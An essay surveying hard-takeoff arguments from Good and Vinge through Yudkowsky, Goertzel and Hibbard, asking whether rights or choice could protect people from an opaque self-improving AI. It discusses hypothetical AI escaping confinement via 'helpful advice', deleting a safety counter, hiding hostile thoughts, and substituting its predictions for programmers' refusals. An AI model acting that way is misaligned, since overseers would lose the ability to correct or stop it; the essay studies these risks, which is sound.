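# Hard takeoff and opacity: could rights or individual choice protect people from a self-improving AI they cannot understand?

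## 1965 to 1993: the argument and the terms it needs

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability in minutes, hours or days. Writers usually propose recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, in which an AI changes itself or builds a successor, and the resulting system is better at doing the same work. If each round of gains speeds up the next, the process is called an intelligence explosion.

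One reason people fear a hard takeoff is that if a system surpassed its makers over a weekend, perhaps nobody could follow what it was doing. It is not obvious how a person could then claim a right against it or refuse what it offered. Individuals ordinarily use rights and free choice to protect themselves from employers, companies and states, but these consist of people and act at human speed. The idea that self-improving machines would leave human intelligence behind took its standard form in 1965, and the best-known statement of the idea that nobody could foresee what came next appeared in 1993.

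### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with a hope: human survival, he wrote, depends on building such a machine early. The argument for an explosion fills a single paragraph of the paper, and it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
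2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors could do the same, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

Good's last step holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many later quotations leave out. An overseer (a person or institution whose job is to watch, correct or stop an AI system) would therefore learn how to do that job from the machine itself. Good expected his theory of the brain to partly explain the first machine's behaviour. He asked of the later ones, which other machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

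The argument is weakest in the step from the first successor to later ones. Suppose people build machine A, which is better at design than they are. A can then design a machine, B, that is better than any machine people could design, including A. The definition doesn't specify how much better B is, or guarantee that B can find a further improvement of the same size. For ability to keep growing at that rate, improvement must not get harder faster than ability grows.

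In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made this assumption explicit and named it the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also showed how it might fail. A 10% gain in one generation might yield only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series would be smarter than its maker, as the argument requires, but none would be more than about 21% above the starting point. A steady 10% gain per generation would produce more than a tenfold rise in 25 generations.

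Which series is closer to the truth is an empirical question, and there is evidence that research does get harder. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites a fall in American drug approvals from over forty per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. But such figures come from human researchers, whose native ability stayed about the same while their problems got harder. In an intelligence explosion the researchers improve too, and the drug figures don't show whether their ability would grow fast enough to offset the harder problems.

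The idea of a threshold predates the 1965 paper. John von Neumann, working on self-reproducing automata in the late 1940s, supposed that below some critical size each automaton can build only something simpler than itself, and that above that size the process can become "explosive". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote the passage and note that he had no precise definition of complexity.

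Once a process crosses the threshold for self-sustaining growth, it may grow slowly or quickly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to k others. Such a reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons arrive late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

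The counterpart for AI is the generation time, which is how long one full round of AI improving AI takes. Later mathematical work, such as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described a process that might shorten the rounds, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. If processors double in speed with every two years of design work, and the designers are AIs running on those processors, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The thirteenth would take about four hours. Without physical limits, the entire infinite series would fit into four years, but physics does not allow this. A speed explosion is separate from an intelligence explosion, since machines can get faster without getting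 smarter, but a hard takeoff is easier to imagine with both.

### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through self-aware computers, networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology.

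His case for unpredictability starts from evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because the world has to test each variation. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. He called the arrival of such machines a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought careful science fiction writers had noticed the effect early, because their extrapolations kept leading to something they could not describe, and it kept moving closer to the present.

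A distinction later in the essay supports this better than the evolutionary story does. Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running at a higher speed, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. A forecaster can predict something about a weakly superhuman system by asking what a person would do with more time, but that method doesn't work for a strongly superhuman one. People might still be able to predict or check some things about a stronger mind, a question that researchers took up in earnest from 2013 on.

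The essay is vague about speed. Vinge writes that the change would come "perhaps in the blink of an eye" and would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He mentions major changes within hours only when citing a story by the novelist Greg Bear. He also asks how things would stand "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman system appeared, and admits that he has only analogies to go on, chiefly the rise of humankind. These are reasons to expect a change that is quick by historical standards, but they do not show that it would take days rather than years.

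Vinge was more definite about control. Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had suggested in 1986 that people could confine superhuman devices physically or with built-in rules, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge argued against confinement with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. At that ratio, a year of your thinking takes about half a minute of their time.

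The prisoner in this story is no cleverer than the guards, which makes the example stronger. But the example assumes that the guards act on the prisoner's advice. They could study each piece for as long as they liked before acting, and if they ignored all of it they would be in no danger from it, though they would then have no use for the prisoner. The pressure to act comes from competition outside the house, and the rest of Vinge's argument also depends on competition. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so rivals would favour the dangerous version. Laws against building such machines, he argued, would merely ensure that somebody else got them first.

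Vinge says little about rights in the essay, but one passage bears on them. He expected superhuman minds to exchange so much information that parts of a self could be copied or merged. He concluded that the new era would not fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes that minds are separate and stable. Rights, as courts apply them, rest on a similar assumption, that the person who holds them stays the same person and has a boundary others may not cross.

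### Takeoffs and kinds of opacity

Later writers sorted these scenarios by how long the rise takes. A soft takeoff, the opposite of a hard one, spreads the same rise over years or decades, which gives society time to respond. A rise over a few months falls between the two. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it takes months or years. A town council that meets monthly would meet 120 times during a ten-year takeoff and probably not at all during a three-day one.

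An intelligence explosion need not be a hard takeoff. Thorstad points out that even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. A hard takeoff is also not bad by definition. Yudkowsky, who argues that one is possible, says that whether an AI's great power turns out well or badly depends on its goals.

"Nobody could understand it" also covers several different situations, with different remedies:

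- *Opacity of pace*: people could understand each step, but there are too many, too fast, to review. A bookkeeper who needs five minutes to check an invoice and receives a thousand a day would need 83 hours to check one day's post.
- *Opacity of reasons*: people can see the action but not why the system took it. A driver sees the navigation app leave the motorway and cannot tell whether it is avoiding an accident or a toll.
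- *Opacity of consequences*: people can see the action and the stated reason, but cannot tell what the action will lead to. A patient knows which new drug the doctor prescribed and what it is for, and neither of them knows what it does after twenty years.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had described all of these in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), five years before the intelligence-explosion paper. He was thinking of programs that learned to play checkers and, after ten to twenty hours of training and play, could beat the person who had programmed them. He wrote that machines work so fast that people may not understand how a machine did a task until long after it has finished. When a machine learns, he argued, its operator also loses sight of "the real tactical intentions" behind many of its operations, which makes it harder to foresee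 damage outside the game in time to intervene. In his business example, a bottle factory runs a program for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Still, Wiener thought that people might well, in principle, be able to build only machines whose workings they could eventually understand. He worried that they would understand them too late. A pause or a slower machine would help with that, but it would not help the dog in Vinge's example, which does not catch up however long it has.

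### From speed to the failure of rights

The full argument, from a fast takeoff to the failure of rights, is a reconstruction. Its authors make it in pieces, over several decades, and neither of the papers of 1965 and 1993 argues about individual rights at any length. Put together, it goes:

1. AI that improves AI rises from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability in minutes, hours or days.
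2. Overseers cannot follow the actions of a system that rises so fast and so far.
3. A right or a free choice protects a person only if
   - someone can tell that a breach of the right is happening, or what the person is choosing;
   - someone can tell in time;
   - someone who can tell has the power to act;
   - the person also has protection against what others choose.
4. Against such a system these conditions fail, so rights and free choice do not protect people from it.

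Suppose a tenant's lease forbids the landlord to enter without notice. The clause protects her if she or a neighbour sees him going in before he has taken her furniture, and can get help from a court or a locksmith. It does not protect her from a man downstairs who chooses to store petrol in his kitchen.

Wiener saw why an overseer needs knowledge, timing and power together. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An overseer who has an off switch but doesn't know when to press it is in much the same position. The sorcerer's apprentice knows that the broom is flooding the house, but he might drown if he had to search his master's library for the charm to stop it.

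Protection against other people's choices is a separate requirement, because it can fail even if an AI system improves slowly and people understand it. Someone who fully understands the system and declines to use it can still be harmed by what it does for a neighbour or a rival company. Vinge's point about laws is similar, that when one party abstains, others can still go ahead. So even a reader who rejects the first two premises has some reason to doubt that individual choice is enough.

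Opacity may not make rights fail, because the conditions require only that someone can tell when a right has been breached, and that need not be the person who holds it. Few depositors can judge whether their bank is solvent, so they rely on auditors and regulators who can. The second premise therefore has to hold for every overseer, including any helped by other AI systems. Some kinds of opacity also do more damage than others. A householder does not need to know why a machine cut off her water to know that it did, so opacity of reasons leaves many plain breaches of rights visible. Opacity of pace may mean that she finds out too late. Opacity of consequences hurts free choice most, since a person who consents to something whose effects nobody can foresee knows little about what she is agreeing to.

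The system might harm no one, but the conclusion implies that people's rights and choices after takeoff began would not be what protected them. Any protection would have to be in place beforehand, in the system's goals or in the decision whether to build it. Vinge thought the singularity was unavoidable, but he wrote that small things start avalanches and that people still had the freedom to set the initial conditions. He was not sure what the right nudge would be.

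## 2001 to 2004: the first plans for a hard takeoff, and the dispute over building in individual rights

If protection has to be in place before a takeoff begins, someone has to work out what to build. Yudkowsky (2001) made an early, nearly book-length attempt in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes.

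The plan assumes the worst about both speed and opacity. Yudkowsky compares this to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected number of drivers, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He therefore asks designers to prepare for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, by an AI whose thinking people cannot read and which could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried. He assumes a very fast takeoff partly as a safety margin and partly because he considers it the most likely outcome.

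### Controlled ascent

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote a program called Eurisko, made of rules of thumb that could rewrite other rules, including the rules that did the rewriting. Yudkowsky thinks the risk that Eurisko would take off was tiny. He was disturbed that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered the risk, whereas physicists on the Manhattan Project had calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. If Eurisko had taken off, nothing in its design would have guided what happened next.

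His remedy was "controlled ascent", a temporary delay in which a self-improving AI waits for its programmers to catch up. He thought this might be necessary because an AI could take off once it had enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting its own code. Neither depends on how much the programmers have taught it about what people value, so the AI could be able to take off long before its goals were ready.

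The simplest version is a counter. A new rule of thumb counts as one improvement, and so does a successful change to a setting. Suppose that a primitive self-improving program makes 1,000 improvements on a normal day. The programmers press a switch to validate what it has done so far, and the counter adds up the improvements they haven't validated:

- At 10,000, the programmers may get an early alert.
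- At 50,000, the system stops improving itself, stays awake and calls the programmers.
- At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.
- At 51,050, a separate piece of code forces a shutdown, in case the system's own goals have failed to produce one.

The gap between stopping and shutting down leaves room for automatic learning. The program has to check the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. At the normal rate, the programmers could take a two-week holiday and come back to 14,000 improvements, well short of the limit. If the rate jumped to 10,000 an hour while they were away, the system would stop after five hours.

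This directly addresses opacity of pace, since the AI stops and waits for the programmers. But one person who spent a minute on each of 50,000 changes would need about 21 working weeks to read them all, and the switch doesn't require anyone to read them. Yudkowsky says that pressing it signals to the AI that the programmers have been watching and that it "still looked OK as of half an hour ago". Programmers who see no reason to slow down can keep pressing it while the AI makes 10,000 improvements an hour. The counter is useful because it ensures that somebody is present, but that person may understand very little of what the AI is changing.

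Yudkowsky admits that the counter would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very good improvements, or an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He still expects it to deliver 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort. An AI that can read its own code is a harder case, because it might delete the counter as a bug, or notice that something had shut it down for eight hours and ask whether that was bad. From then on, the safeguard works only if the AI agrees with it. So he would give the AI a reason to agree, that improving too far without outside guidance might make its future self unfriendly. In his illustrative figures, the value the AI places on further growth drops from +1,000 to −100 at the first threshold and to −10,000 at the second.

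He also notices that an AI which really understood why it should wait would probably have goals sound enough to survive a fast takeoff anyway, so the delay would be most reliable when it was least needed. He thinks there is a useful middle range, in which an AI can accept that it may be wrong and should ask, without being able to work out the reasons for itself. That seems plausible, since a junior clerk can follow a rule that requires a second signature without knowing much about fraud. But the programmers have to finish their work while the AI is in that range, and in a hard takeoff the AI might pass through it in minutes.

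The delay also has a final limit, which Yudkowsky calls the "Bayesian Boundary". In his design, the AI treats what its programmers say as evidence about what it ought to do. Evidence you were certain you would receive cannot change your beliefs, so once the AI can predict everything the programmers would say, hearing them say it adds nothing. In his view, the AI would still follow any instruction they would have given for valid reasons, whether or not they gave it.

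On this view, a programmer's "no" matters because of the information it carries. But a refusal can also stop an action, whether or not anyone predicted it. A patient who refuses an operation stops the surgeon, whether the surgeon expected the refusal or was confident the patient would consent. Past the boundary, the AI's prediction replaces the refusal, and nobody outside the AI is well placed to tell whether the prediction was right.

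Until then, controlled ascent gives a few programmers a fair chance to notice trouble in time and the power to stop it, but it gives everyone else very little of either. If a project was in the middle of a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky wanted it to call the institute's adviser on Friendly AI. The adviser was to tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky himself, because of the danger of panic. The counter also doesn't restrain a rival project that hasn't installed one. Yudkowsky advised keeping any delay short compared with the project's lead, so a team two weeks ahead could not spend 21 weeks reading.

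### The Sysop

Once the AI had gone through a takeoff and emerged with sound goals, it would have to decide what to do with its power. Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that individual volition, by which he then meant roughly what each person wants and consents to, might be the only thing that mattered. Death, for instance, would be wrong only insofar as somebody didn't want to die.

Yudkowsky thought the likely future was the Sysop Scenario, named after the system operator who runs a computer network. A Sysop is a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". Nobody could kill, harm or alter another person without that person's explicit permission, just as nobody can violate the conservation of momentum. People could otherwise do as they liked with what they owned. Each of the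 six billion people then alive could take an equal share of the solar system, or stay on Earth. Anyone who tried to turn their share into a laser aimed at someone else's house would get an error message.

This would be much stronger than a legal right. Courts usually act after a breach, and only if somebody brings a case, whereas a Sysop would detect an attempted breach and block it. It would meet every condition a right needs to protect people from each other.

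Yudkowsky's case for having only one enforcer starts from *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most of humanity lives as software in independent communities called polises. Suppose that every new superintelligent AI founded a polis with its own rules. Most of the AIs might be decent, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor. (If each had a 1% chance of being one, the chance of at least one among the first hundred would be 63%.) If attack is stronger than defence, the aggressor takes everyone who isn't protected by another superintelligence. If defence is stronger, the decent polises are safe, but so is a "hell polis" whose rulers create people to torture them, and nobody outside can stop it. Yudkowsky concludes that something has to lie underneath all the communities and be able to step in.

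The hell polis is the stronger half of this argument, because a coalition of polises might hold off an aggressor that wasn't far ahead of them, but it couldn't break defences that are assumed to be unbreakable. The card analogy also applies to the Sysop, which comes from the same deck. A 1% chance of disaster on a single draw is better than 63%, but if that draw went badly, people would have no other polis to flee to.

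Yudkowsky replies that people fear concentrated power because they have lived among humans, who evolved to abuse it, and that an AI need not share that tendency. He calls his verdict "strictly contingent" on this claim, and says that if it were false, a Friendly AI would realise this and set up several independent civilisations. The reply will reassure readers who already trust the AI's goals and judgement, but his critics doubted both.

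They argued about it on an internet mailing list that year. In a thread called *Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), Gordon Worley complained that the Sysop would refuse to let him use his own computer, built by his own tiny robots. Yudkowsky challenged the critics to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would forbid. Justin Corwin asked whether he could create some minds of about human level, hurt most of them in a game-theory experiment and then delete them. Yudkowsky replied by asking how Corwin would like to find out that he was a simulation himself, and so had no citizenship rights. Whose rights the Sysop protected would depend on whom it first decided to count as a person.

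Jim Fehlinger took up the challenge differently, writing in the same thread that a Sysop would presumably have to out-think any group of its clients to make sure that no conspiracy could subvert it. If so, nobody could ever check it, and a right against the Sysop would fail because people would lack both the knowledge and the power to enforce it. Fehlinger also asked what would happen if the Sysop, which would have eternity to change, did so in some unforeseen way. Yudkowsky objected that nobody would program it as a Sysop, since it would be a Friendly superintelligence that had decided to take the role. That explains why it might do the job well, but it doesn't give anyone else a way to remove it.

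That August, a poster called Reason (2001) argued more generally, in a thread on the stem cell debate, that a libertarian society needs somebody to coerce the people who would set up a different kind, and that the Sysop is simply the technological version of that somebody. Brian Atkins (2001) answered that the Sysop would not force anyone to live a libertarian life. Both can be right, since a Sysop could let people live as they pleased and still use force against those who tried to rule others. In another thread, *Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001), one poster worried that the Sysop might meet a danger it couldn't handle, and that people would die who might have survived if it had let them disperse. The reply was that the Sysop would warn everyone and could change the arrangement later, which assumes that it would recognise the danger in time.

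A right that works like a law of nature also needs an exact definition. Yudkowsky quotes a passage from *Diaspora* about a society where intervention without consent is physically impossible. A citizen who goes mad there can suffer for tens of thousands of years, too damaged to authorise help. He inserts questions into the quotation, asking how the society defines intervention without consent and why the citizen didn't authorise help in advance. A judge can make an exception for someone in that state, but a law of nature includes one only if its designers thought of the case beforehand.

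### What people would want if they knew more

Three years later the plan had changed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky now uses the word, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

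The proposed AI would do something similar for all of humanity. It would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up together for longer. It would act where these wishes agreed, giving more weight to those that were strong and settled. If there was no agreement, it would have to fail visibly and safely.

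Fred with knowledge of the boxes is almost the same man as before. Fred after years of study, with many of his old beliefs gone, might be a stranger to him. Yudkowsky uses the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person whose volition it is:

- *Short distance*: you would readily agree if somebody explained it.
- *Medium distance*: you would agree after a long education and a lot of argument.
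- *Long distance*: your present self would find it "blankly incomprehensible".

His example of medium distance is Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Fred's volition therefore doesn't include the murder.

The plan itself creates opacity when the AI acts on long-distance volitions, because people couldn't follow its reasons even though it would, in a sense, be acting on their own wishes. Yudkowsky proposes giving such wishes much more weight as vetoes than as commands. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one can now grasp. That may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop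 them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

The argument is that a mistaken veto usually does less damage than a mistaken command, because a veto excludes only one narrow future, while a command excludes all but one. A veto can still do great damage if it blocks the cure for a disease, or if vetoes accumulate. Someone living under hundreds of them would keep finding her options blocked, and nobody could tell her why.

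Yudkowsky also hoped that the AI would run the world through a small set of background rules, simple enough for people to learn in a reasonable time. People could then predict what would happen to them and more easily notice breaches of a right. He thought such a world would be easier to understand than any modern legal system. However, he listed the comprehensible rules among the guesses that programmers should leave out of the starting design. While revising the essay, he added the rules about vetoes to that list, unless they turned out not to obstruct later changes. Both sets of rules are predictions about what humanity would choose, so people cannot rely on them as guarantees.

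Yudkowsky saw the danger in claiming to know what people really want. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter for other people, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow that person's volition while the person protests. But Yudkowsky thought this rule made sense among humans because they predict each other badly and like to meddle, and that an AI called for different precautions. He suggested that complete silence might be a suitable response to a person who disagreed with the AI's conclusions, because people who could consult their wiser selves would stop working out their own philosophies. That person could see what the AI had done to her life but would have nobody to appeal to.

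### The case against starting with rights

Yudkowsky objects to the seemingly simpler plan of having the AI extrapolate each person separately and give each the life they would want, because it could never be undone. He argues that a collective system could become an individual one if humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured it, but not the reverse, because no single person's volition has the authority to rewrite the rules on how individuals interact. Any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

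The programmers would also have to decide who counts as an individual. An AI that examined a six-month-old baby's mind would find no wish to become an adult. If it followed only the baby's own volition, it might turn the baby into an extremely capable infant that never became a person in the sense its parents hoped for. Yudkowsky raises similar questions about people with Alzheimer's disease and about chimpanzees. Under a collective start, everyone's wishes about such cases would count.

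The baby example does show that a system of individual choice needs some judgement about who is able to choose, which no individual's choice can supply. But it doesn't show that a majority should have the last word on everything else. The argument about reversibility also has a flaw, which Yudkowsky himself describes. If 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and for those people the collective start would be the irreversible one. He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to add a rule against it to the design, because he thinks extra rules bring extra errors and might exclude something better than he could foresee.

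Christian Rovner, whose questions appear at the end of the essay, is uncomfortable with that. Yudkowsky tells him that an AI can learn that a right is inalienable only from the people who believe it, since nobody has recorded it anywhere else. He asks whether Rovner wants a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner says he wants it to have power only over the people who hold it. Yudkowsky replies that this already settles on an individual system for everybody. When Rovner objects that libertarianism means not imposing your volition on others, Yudkowsky asks him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Rovner ends by saying that he thinks he understands, but that it still feels uncomfortable.

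His discomfort seems reasonable, because Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting point that allows coercion. Yudkowsky had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the slightest touch without consent, but he was no longer sure. He argues for caution by imagining members of al-Qaeda who are programming a superintelligence and honestly want to avoid ruining the future. We would not advise them to write in whatever they felt most certain about, so he thinks we shouldn't do it either. If he set down ten rights himself, he says, he would get "at least three Wrong". With a 70% chance of getting each one correct, he would have less than a 3% chance of getting all ten, and even at 95% each the chance would be about 60%.

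These figures are a strong argument against a list that nobody can ever change, but a weaker one against a list that people can amend, as they can most constitutions, usually by a harder procedure than an ordinary vote. Yudkowsky could answer that the amendment procedure would then be the real starting design, which programmers would have to get right at the first attempt. They would, but the same is true of the extrapolation method in his own plan. If removing a right required the agreement of 90% of extrapolated humanity, that right would have protected the 20% in his example. He guesses that humanity would write itself a bill of rights soon after the start, but that may be too late to protect the 20%.

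Yudkowsky's own last safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person the programmers might appoint for their tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome before the AI started for good, and approve or reject it. Yudkowsky would let the programmers stop the AI but not steer it. If the judge said no, the programmers could try another method of extrapolation, up to about three in all, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the logarithm of three to base two).

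The judge is the only overseer outside the AI who would have knowledge, time and power together under the plan. But she would have them only once, since there would be no switch after the final start. It is also unclear how much she would understand. Yudkowsky asks how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. He is certain that even a good future will contain something that horrifies us. A judge who vetoed everything that horrified her would therefore stop good futures along with bad ones. If she made allowances for her own prejudices, she might approve something terrible.

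Later writers have mostly attacked the idea that a coherent volition exists. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea of a hidden goal shared by all humanity, and holds that people instead have the detailed moralities of their own cultures. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that the plan gives precedence to an unknowable ideal, as if there were a true set of values to discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims at many different human goals and doesn't assume that they lead to one endpoint. If these critics are right, an AI that worked as intended would find little or nothing to do and shut down.

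The 2026 position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* comes closer to Rovner's complaint. It criticises coherent extrapolated volition for being "volitional all the way down", and proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish could override. An AI with this floor would not deceive people even if idealised humanity endorsed some kindly deception, whereas an AI on the 2004 plan would. The paper argues that these constraints should be fixed in advance because almost any set of goals needs them to succeed. That partly answers the worry about getting three in ten wrong, and an honest AI would make breaches easier to detect. But the same argument doesn't support most individual rights, because plenty of goals can succeed without the consent of the people they affect, which is one reason people want rights.

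### Choice as one value among three

Three months before the 2004 essay, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a different plan in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004). He proposes that AI should follow a principle called Voluntary Joyous Growth, which means maximising happiness, growth and choice. By growth he means an increase in the amount and complexity of the patterns in the universe. He included choice because an AI that maximised only happiness and growth might painlessly destroy unhappy minds and replace them with better ones.

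Choice is not an absolute right in this scheme. When two beings want incompatible things, the AI sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. Goertzel says that the three values need to be weighted against each other but gives no weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. If a woman's wish to go on living as she does is worth 10 points of choice, and the AI could get 8 points of extra happiness and growth from the matter she is made of, it leaves her alone. If a later version of the AI finds a use for that matter worth 12 points, it overrides her wish, even though she has not changed. With fixed weights, this protection shrinks as the AI gets better at finding alternatives, and in a hard takeoff it would get better very quickly.

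Goertzel considers a version that puts choice first and uses happiness and growth only to settle conflicts. That would protect the woman as long as nobody else's choice conflicted with hers. He prefers the more flexible principle because the stricter one would permit a future in which every mind chose to play video games alone for eternity, even if they were all unhappy.

Goertzel's technical reason for wanting something so abstract is that an AI that keeps rewriting itself may not keep all its goals. He suspects that a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" is less likely to survive than a short general principle, and he expects the same problem with the complicated mix of values that people call humane. This is an intuition that he wanted to test on simple self-modifying AIs. If he is right, that is bad for individual rights, because the goals most likely to last would be the ones that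 had least to do with particular people.

Goertzel is unusually frank about promises. More people would accept a takeoff if they had a guarantee that anyone who wished could go on living on Earth as before, but he doubts that anyone could keep such a guarantee. He sees three options:

1. Lie, and tell people that they can have the guarantee.
2. Try to persuade them that the risk is worth taking.
3. Go ahead against most people's will.

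He chooses persuasion and hopes to convince a majority, after which "democracy is satisfied". People who voted no would face the same risk as those who voted yes.

The alternative, which Goertzel likes less, is an "AI Big Brother", or Singularity Steward. This AI would be somewhat smarter than people but would not improve itself. It would keep human life roughly as it is and prevent anyone from building dangerous technology. It might scan brains around the world for thoughts about self-modifying AI and, in extreme cases, alter the brains of researchers who persisted. He says the idea grates on his values but may be the best option if nobody arrives quickly enough at a confident theory of how self-improving AIs turn out.

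A Steward would at least deal with speed, by preventing the takeoff. Goertzel thought it could depend on humans to survive, which would leave people some power over it, and he would allow a move towards takeoff only if the Steward and the vast majority of people agreed. The Steward would also protect everyone from reckless neighbours. But it would read everybody's thoughts, so people would lose one of their most basic rights in order to keep the others. He expected that the most likely builder of such a system would be a power bloc pursuing its own interests.

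### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this problem of interests came first. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argues that the Singularity Institute had left out politics. The most powerful AIs, he wrote, would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not the five-thousand-dollar ones on researchers' desks. The computers' owners would set the AIs' goals. Corporations would want profit, and governments political and military power. The institute's guidelines used words such as "valid" and "good" without strict definitions, so the owners could define them to suit themselves. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development.

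Yudkowsky had already argued against regulation in 2001. He thought legislators would pick whatever sounded most plausible, probably something like unbreakable laws of robotics, and that nobody could write a law that a court could verify and that also guaranteed a Friendly AI. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects tending to have the brightest researchers. This argument is about researchers' competence, but Hibbard was concerned with who owned the AI. A researcher may know how to make an AI care about everyone and still work for somebody who wants it to care about shareholders. An agency could also be useful without a full theory of Friendliness, by checking whether a project had an improvements counter and whether anyone responded when it went off.

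Hibbard reports that Goertzel suggested the dispute depended on how quickly the singularity would develop. If a takeoff lasted only hours, an agency would have to finish its work beforehand, and the struggle over who sets the goals would also come earlier, which makes politics before the takeoff more important.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found the same omission in the later plan. If the AI discovered no coherent volition and shut itself down, nothing would stop others from building superintelligence by other methods. He also doubted that a government would leave a successful project alone. He cites George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee whose work the American government tried to suppress after he applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977.

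Hibbard wanted continuing interaction between the AI and humanity, and he thought the institute's plan instead computed a "final" volition in advance. That criticism is partly unfair, since Yudkowsky presents extrapolated volition as a starting point that could replace itself, and he expected direct voting to take over as people grew wiser. The plans still differ, because Hibbard's AI would learn from people showing that they were unhappy with what it did, while the AI in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay tries to predict their objections and act on them beforehand: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". Changing the rules before anyone suffers is better if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the people affected may have no other way to make the AI respond to them.

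Hibbard's alternative also has a weakness. He would train AI to increase human happiness, which it would recognise from people's expressions. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI with a goal like that might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answers that a superintelligence could surely tell a human being from a drawing. But an AI that could tell them apart might still not prefer the human being if drawings also satisfied the goal it had actually learned.

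Unlike the other plans, regulation would create overseers outside the project who have legal power to act before a takeoff begins. It would also protect people from what their neighbours chose to build, as far as the law could reach. In 2001 Yudkowsky had dismissed calls to give up AI altogether because they spoke of what "we" must do, and he thought humanity was not nearly united enough to justify the word. Hibbard's agency would face the same problem once the leading project was in another country.

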